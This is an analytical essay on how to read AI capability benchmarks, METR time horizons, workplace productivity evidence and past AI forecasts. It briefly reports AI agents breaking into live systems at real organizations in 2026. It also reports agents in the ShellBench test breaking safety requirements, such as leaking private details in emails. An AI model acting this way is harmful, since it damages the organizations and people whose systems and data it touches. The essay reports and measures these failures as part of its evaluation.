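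This 74% is how often the model matched or beat a professional, not the share of work that AI can do. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time and so score 57%, which is lower than GPT-5.2 Pro's score. However, experts can prefer a document that contains a serious mistake, and according to Under30CEO, they agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks.

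The hosts of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors had guessed that AI would win 10% of such comparisons. After reading the GDPval paper, they raised their estimate to 25–30%, but they didn't believe its figure of 47.6%. Their doubts were reasonable about AI's performance in an ordinary office, where assignments are messier, but the best score on the test itself passed 70% within five months.

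OpenAI said at launch that the models weren't replacing entire jobs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge*. GDPval also has only about 30 tasks per occupation, so a score of 74% for accountants alone would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. One version of the paper's abstract describes the test as covering "real-world economically valuable tasks", while another adds that these are "digital knowledge-work" tasks. The second is more accurate, since the test doesn't cover work such as nursing a patient or repairing a roof.

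The Remote Labor Index, made by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. On average, clients paid $600 per project and freelancers reported spending 29 hours. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations from photographs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 4%.

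The test set-up may explain part of this failure. Programs like Photoshop don't run in the test's Linux environment, and the first models tested had only an hour per project. The makers later installed more software and set a much longer time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 4%. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* presented the low scores as a finding about professional work in general. That goes too far, because the makers chose projects that graders could judge by looking or listening, and models are weaker at multimedia than at text.

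AA-Briefcase is closer to ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects that each last several weeks, with nearly 2,000 source files between them. The files contain thousands of emails and chat messages, some of which contradict one another. The AI has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations. At launch, Claude Fable 5 met the most requirements overall, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three.

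The rest of its work may still have had value. As with exact-match scoring, a model can meet most of the requirements and still complete very few tasks perfectly.

Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5, but it's hard to tell by how much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with 1811 points. These points are an Elo rating, as used in chess, which compares the models with each other. Even a large rise in a model's rating doesn't show how many assignments it completes.

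### What GDPx's 12% means

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released a test called GDPx on November 2, 2026. Models get up to eight hours per task in fields from chip design to law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

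The top model, Opus 5.5, scored 12%, which is SemiAnalysis's equally weighted average across 11 fields. Some fields grade each task as a pass or a fail and others use a continuous scale, as menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains. Under30CEO's statement that the model "clears only 12% of the work" therefore oversimplifies the score. Opus 5.5 averaged nearly 15% in nine of the fields, but its zeros in law and finance lowered the overall figure.

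Safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Astra ranks first when those three fields are excluded. The lower scores are a fair measure of what the models can do for a customer who runs into the same filters, but a poor measure of what they could do for someone with unrestricted access.

The tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Those start-ups benefit if the test shows that models still need expert data, while OpenAI, which made GDPval, benefits if models look useful. These incentives don't show that a score is wrong, but they are a reason to look at the tasks before accepting a claim about a whole profession.

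### Everyday errands in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested less demanding work. Its 100 tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip, are based on more than 10 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. Each task comes with a realistic collection of files, usually well over a hundred, some of them out of date. Twelve models attempted the tasks in up to five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each.

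In one task, the model has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it's closed that evening for a private event. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the files that supported their choice, although the user had asked for them. These attempts received the same failing grade that choosing the closed restaurant would have.

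This strictness makes sense if the user needs to check the answer. But "the model failed 71% of the time" would give the wrong idea of how well it picks restaurants.

GPT-6 Astra did best overall, passing 62.5% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 1.1 percentage points of it, and Sol cost about a sixth as much in tokens.

Safety failures were still common, with 15.7% of all attempts breaking at least one safety requirement, such as keeping private details out of an email. Astra had the lowest rate, at 9.4%. Some of these failures were omissions rather than harmful actions. For example, one answer failed the requirement to keep a child's school pickup covered because it never mentioned the pickup.

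The test also has several commercial ties. The lead researcher works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw's own harness came first, but its lead of 0.01 percentage points over a harness called Pi is too small to be a reason to prefer it. Another partner, Parsewave, makes training tasks for AI labs. GPT-6.1 Sol competed in the test and also graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Human graders agreed with about 90% of its verdicts on individual requirements. However, when Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions graded repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

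### Why the scores are so far apart

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give graders almost the same question, yet in February 2026 the best scores were 74% and 4% respectively. Most of this gap must come from the tasks and the tools, since the grading can't explain it. GDPval mainly involves research and writing in common office formats, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take about four times as long and require detailed work with images, sound and video.

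Searching for information makes tasks harder even within a single test. On AA-Briefcase, the stronger models met about 55% of requirements that depended only on the instructions, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write AI tests, found a larger difference between two of its benchmarks. TechInformed reported a top score of 67% on the benchmark without tools and under 25% on *APEX-Agents* (2026), in which models work across files and applications as bankers, consultants and lawyers do. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the need to search may not explain the whole difference.

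APEX-Agents is also hard by design. Its makers used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how much this made them unlike normal work. ShellBench, by contrast, started from common requests. Even with identical grading, a benchmark built from such requests would probably produce higher scores than one whose writers looked for tasks that models can't do.

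Strict grading lowers scores further. In a test with 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals, the best system completed 26.2%. A single missing file or error failed the whole assignment. The PYMNTS headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* is accurate under that rule, but a manager who can fix a small error in five minutes would judge the same work differently.

The harness can affect scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on which harnesses the tester compares. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a test of 676 tasks on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them on its first try in OpenClaw, but only 39.2% when it worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. OpenClaw includes ready-made recipes for common chores, and its advantage disappeared on tasks that had no recipe. In ShellBench, where every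 harness gave the model access to files and a command line, the choice of harness accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model for about 96%.

Averaging these scores would not give the share of work that AI can do. A company deciding whether to use a model for insurance reports should look for a test with similar files and grading, or try the model on some of its own old reports.

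### How small errors add up

Errors compound in office work as they do in exact-match scores and the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model has to find 40 figures in a company's files to calculate what the company is worth, and one wrong figure ruins the valuation. If it gets each figure right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of success is $p^{40}$. This is 30% at 97% accuracy per figure and 67% at 99%, so a gain of two percentage points in accuracy more than doubles the number of usable valuations. For a job with 80 figures, the chances fall to 9% and 45%.

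A model can also improve its chances by checking its own work. If it notices and corrects a share $c$ of its errors, its chance of completing a job with $n$ steps becomes

$$\big[1-(1-p)(1-c)\big]^n .$$

With 97% accuracy and two-thirds of errors corrected, 99% of the figures end up right, and the chance of a correct valuation is again 67%. A forecaster who assumes that errors always accumulate will therefore be too pessimistic about models that get better at checking. It would be too optimistic, though, to assume that a model can do 40 steps in a row because it did one well.

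Real steps aren't equally hard, though, and ShellBench's repeated attempts show how much whole tasks differ in difficulty too. If Astra had an independent 62.5% chance of passing each attempt at every task, it would pass all three attempts 24% of the time and at least one 95% of the time. The actual figures, averaged over harnesses and effort levels, were 48.8% and 75.1%. Astra succeeded every time in about half of cases and failed every time in about a quarter, so its results varied only in the remaining quarter.

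This is better for a user than random failure, because someone who learns which errands Astra handles reliably can delegate those and keep the rest. Trying again helps with the quarter of tasks with unpredictable results but does little for the tasks Astra always fails. The Apple test showed a similar pattern, with its best set-up solving 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times. The second figure matters more to someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

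### Merged code in OpenAI's Codex project

Records of use avoid some of these problems because they cover tasks that people chose to do. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that developers merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided the hours among the days each contributor had worked on the change. It then looked at the 41 core contributors.

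| Quarter | Working days recorded | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so the last column suggests that AI contributed a lot on those days. Epoch's summary compares 2% in the second quarter of 2025 with 8% a year later. But the 2% is only two days, and the share then stayed at or below 1% for the rest of 2025 before rising more clearly in 2026.

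The number of hours is much less certain than the trend. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also had no record of how long the changes would have taken without AI. The trend could be partly misleading if AI writes longer code than a person would, because the estimators might count extra length as extra work.

Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved because people may use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon using AI to build a testing tool that would have taken 30 hours by hand. Without AI, the engineer might have decided the tool wasn't worth building and spent the afternoon on something else. In that case, the project gained a tool but didn't save 30 hours of work.

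These contributors were also building a coding agent, so they had better access to one, and more reason to use it, than most developers. Their record is useful evidence of what skilled people can do with AI, but it can't replace a controlled comparison such as METR's first trial, in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### From code to products and profits

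Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The 180% is the top of a range, so comparing it with the 30% may overstate the gap between the growth in coding and the growth in releases.

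A loss of this kind is what one would expect if AI speeds up only part of the job. Suppose writing code takes a share $f$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part $s$ times as fast. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

A 180% increase means $s$ is 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases rise by 30%. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what users complain about. AI can help with those parts too, so this limit isn't permanent. The flat downloads are a different problem, since users don't necessarily want more software just because developers can make it.

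Company profits show a similar delay. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey question about profit would miss a gain that grew from small to large, because the company would answer "yes" in both years. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it can benefit both from companies' interest in AI and from their trouble with it. Still, the survey does not support claims that the spread of agents has already raised profits at most large companies.

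### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the economy a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and people deciding to use those products and reorganize their work around them. Each stage has its own obstacles, so a jump in model ability may take years to affect most workplaces.

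Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had described it as accurate, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

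The best-known reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), came from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress. It argues that individuals can use AI before their institutions adopt it. A doctor, for example, can ask a chatbot about a case long before the hospital has approved its use. AI companies face even fewer obstacles, because they can use their own models for research without persuading a customer or a regulator. If this sped up research enough, models could improve dramatically while hospitals were still evaluating earlier versions.

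The Codex record fits this reply better than the McKinsey survey does, since the heaviest use was among people who build AI. But the gap between coding and releases supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it appeared in software, where there are few regulators who could cause delays. Some abilities also cause harm without any institution adopting them. In 2026, AI agents broke into live systems at real organizations, which showed that the cyber abilities measured in tests also worked outside tests.

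Slow adoption is weaker evidence for their theory than it may seem, because unreliable models would also cause it. A bank might leave an AI agent unused because the bank's procedures are outdated, or because the agent makes too many mistakes. To tell which, a researcher could give the bank a more reliable agent without changing the bank's procedures. If the bank soon benefited, the old agent's mistakes were probably the main obstacle. If nothing changed, slow reorganization would look like a better explanation.

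## Time horizons as a basis for forecasts

To predict when AI will be able to do a particular job, a forecaster needs a measure that keeps its meaning as models improve. Percentage scores are poorly suited to this. According to Understanding AI, Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult academic questions, is harder than MMLU, but it's difficult to say by how much. When a test saturates and testers move to another, the old trend line stops. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by putting every task on a single scale, the time it takes a skilled person, and many forecasts of rapid progress now build on it.

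### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

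Each model then tries each task several times, and each try counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. A computer finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit each model's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate $p$ follows from the same two numbers:

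$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR plots the 50% horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line. In METR's original paper on time horizons (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

### From 289 minutes to seven seconds

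On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.58,$$

and with that slope one can work out the rest:

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure for Opus 4.5 in the last row comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, so it is not good evidence of how long a task the model can complete with near-perfect reliability. One of the paper's main authors warned, in a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026, that nobody can fit 99% horizons to such data. Doing so would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken,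 even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The 50% figure is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

### Doubling times and the March 2026 correction

In January METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. With these tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new trend measures something slightly different.

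Small differences in doubling time have a large effect on a forecast. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 109 days grows about 10-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days about 17-fold. The 109-day and 89-day figures are both METR estimates of the trend since 2024, made with the same method and many of the same tasks, but the growth they predict over two years differs by nearly a factor of three.

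In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. The flatter curves lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so progress looked slightly faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut is equivalent to less than six weeks of progress.

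In an analysis published after the correction, METR found larger sources of uncertainty. Under the fitted curve, a strong model should pass very short tasks almost every time, so a few careless failures flatten the slope. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9.

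The choice of tasks and errors in their lengths also matter:

| Calculation | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

Leaving out the public tasks lowers the result mainly because Opus 4.6 did so well on a handful of machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization, so the drop probably reflects how much a few tasks can move the result. The adjustment for task lengths is very rough. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are the most likely to have overestimated lengths, because a guess that is too high can put a task in that group.

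All four values fit within METR's wide confidence interval. The highest is about 2.2 times the lowest, a little over one doubling. That difference matters a lot to someone choosing a model for a ten-hour job, but it would move a forecast by only about five months.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's set has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and says that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. Solving one more of those 5 raises the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points.

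*How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about an earlier stage, when only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered for the newest models. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, and AI companies were deliberately training models for both. The post argues that the companies had other incentives for this training, and doesn't accuse them of doing it to improve their models' horizons. It also argues that the graph is unlikely to generalize because it measures exactly what the companies were working on.

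METR's author concedes that companies can train models on any task a computer can grade, which makes it hard to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. But someone who wants to forecast progress in cybersecurity has no reason to discount skill that came from cybersecurity training. The problem arises when forecasters apply the same trend line to work that companies can't train models for as easily.

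METR's update of November 20, 2026 tested some of that work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, warned that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

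Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised by the results on open-ended work. These results mean that a forecaster needs a separate trend for judgment, instead of assuming it keeps pace with coding. They don't rule out fast progress in judgment, since models may have been even worse at it a year earlier.

### What an eight-hour horizon means

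A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs to do it, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can take over an employee's working day. METR's professionals have little background on each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the project would often finish the same work much sooner. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models' results on ShellBench's everyday errands were similarly uneven.

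Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held for a model with a 16-hour software horizon, its horizon for visual computer work would be between 10 and 24 minutes. In one benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and METR's author doesn't know why, since price should be a decent guide to the hours of work involved.

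METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. Similarly, human reviewers in its maintainer study rejected many patches that had passed automatic tests.

The tidiness of the tasks becomes a bigger problem when forecasters extend the trend to months or years. People rarely spend a year on a project without talking to anyone, but METR's author said that none of the tasks involved interacting with a person. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could finish the whole project alone. Different assumptions about such tasks would produce different trends.

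### How reliable is the slope?

A METR author defends the long-run trend even though the individual measurements are imprecise. GPT-2, a 2019 model, might have had a time horizon of half a second or of three seconds. Reaching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes takes about 12.5 doublings from half a second, or about 10 from three seconds. Over the six years between the two models, that is a doubling every 5.7 months or every 7.2. A sixfold error at the start of the trend therefore changes the doubling time by only about a month and a half.

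This is a strong defense of the trend since 2019, but a much weaker one of the apparent acceleration since 2024. If METR has overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks by a factor of two, that adds one false doubling, which hardly matters in a trend with 12 doublings. But a horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles only about four times a year, so removing one of those doublings would lengthen the doubling time to nearly four months. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so this kind of error could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

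Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while at other lengths difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

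Some of the fast growth before 2025 may therefore have come from models passing through this easy range. Growth since then is harder to explain that way, because the best models had already reached time horizons of about 50 minutes by early 2025. Fithian's estimates also predict results on unseen data better than METR's do, so his objection is a reason to improve the measure rather than abandon it.

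The assumed doubling time can determine a forecast's result. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, about 7.6 doublings from a time horizon of 50 minutes. Those doublings would take about four and a half years at seven months each, and METR's extrapolation gave 2030. At 89 days each, they would take less than two years.

If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the range of possible dates becomes wider still. A METR author accepts that there is a good argument that it will shrink, because an AI with fully general ability could do tasks of any length, so horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. But there is little data on how much faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the one setting that controls this can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

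AI may already be speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) reported on an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR mainly found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

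Outsiders can't properly check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers, which is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment. OpenAI's index shows a smaller difference. Its version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These trends cover different periods and cannot show how much of the difference comes from AI.

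### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published records that allow a more direct test of what a time horizon means in practice. OpenAI released its first report in September 2026 and an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18. Both estimate how often agents finish the work that OpenAI's researchers give them, grouped by how long a person would have needed. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

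In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these records with METR's graph. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Based on benchmarks, he had expected horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the horizons by a factor of more than 100. Naam concluded that such charts are "badly misleading" about real work and that the gap is growing every month.

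In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania cited Naam's chart as a sign that graphs like METR's can mislead. A critic had told him that exponential trends in METR's graph and other measures imply very short timelines.

Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand over without supervision. But the large multiples use horizons that Naam estimated from the newest models' ECI scores, because METR had not measured those models. He used the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. His ratios imply horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 for Google's. The longest measured 80% horizon on his METR chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That comparison avoids the ECI rule but probably understates the gap, since OpenAI's researchers were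 likely using stronger models by October.

Some of the gap was also predictable. Naam notes that experts in a field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert and the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold, which is roughly seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

### Does the gap depend on the success rate?

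Naam's 80% standard is reasonable for someone who wants to delegate work, but it makes the gap look larger than a 50% standard would. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for two groups of tasks. If a typical task in each group falls at the geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives rough horizons for OpenAI's own work:

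| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than the seven-month doubling trend since 2019. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures extrapolate far below two hours, so these estimates deserve little confidence. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes adjustments. But the success rates at least doubled at both task lengths, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made little progress on real research work.

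An 80% horizon can also stay short for reasons that have little to do with task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever the model does, because the researcher asked for something impossible or a tool broke. The model then has to succeed on 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. For a model with Opus 4.5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about 2.5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 289 minutes to about 157. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such failures and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much, but an 80% horizon is still very sensitive to how common these failures are.

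### Two different kinds of success

METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warns that these choices may have changed as agents improved. The records understate how fast the agents are improving if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid jobs that agents usually fail.

An agent's success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they moved to 30% monitoring and 70% software, it would fall to 41% without any change in the agents.

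The two measures also define success differently. An agent passes a METR task if its result meets criteria fixed in advance, while OpenAI reports how often agents complete a job without human intervention. If a researcher steps in after ten minutes to clarify a request, the agent hasn't finished alone, but it may still save the researcher most of an afternoon. Conversely, TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people then have to correct.

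METR's time horizon is a better guide than OpenAI's record to whether models can handle longer well-defined technical problems. OpenAI's record is more useful for judging how much supervision its researchers' agents still need, but only for the mix of work those researchers choose to delegate. Neither measure includes banks' work, so a forecaster would need a similar record from banks to predict when one could leave valuations to an agent.

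## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many older forecasts can now be checked, unlike those that extend METR's trend to 2030. Some predicted test scores, others predicted effects such as revenue or job losses, and others gave a date for general AI. Judging these separately helps because the same person can underestimate test scores and overestimate effects. Whether a forecast comes from an enthusiast or a skeptic, it needs a date and an outcome that someone else can check.

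### Simon, Gates and Hinton

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 no machine could clean a kitchen or hold an ordinary conversation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the failure of Simon's forecast, because it was about what machines would be able to do.

On October 1, 1997, Bill Gates predicted that within ten years "we will have perfected speech recognition and speech output" (Schreiber, *Bill Gates’ predictions about speech recognition*, 2006). He expected both to become a standard part of how people use computers. Ten years later most people still typed, and Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) reported that he was still making similar predictions. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), Pieraccini cites a list of Gates's forecasts that gave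 six different years, from 2002 to 2015, for speech recognition to become mainstream. Pieraccini, who worked on the technology, admits that he made such promises himself. He thinks it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology to meet them.

In an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, Gates said that speech recognition error rates had fallen for a decade but that speech still wasn't better than the keyboard. A program that gets 95% of words right makes about 15 mistakes on a 300-word page, and finding and fixing them can take longer than typing.

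Gates's critics also exaggerated what he had predicted. Techdirt wrote that Gates had been predicting since 1997 that speech would surpass the keyboard within a decade. In the 1997 quotation, however, he expected people to use speech alongside the keyboard and mouse, a forecast that was also wrong, but by less.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice would have made sense only if AI could also do the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes performing procedures and discussing patients with other doctors.

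### Forecasters who underestimated mathematics

MATH is a benchmark of competition math problems. In 2021, the best model scored 6.9% on it. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of future scores. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such high scores. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast.

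A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, including experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but like the earlier forecasters, both underestimated progress on MATH, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on QuALITY, a reading test.

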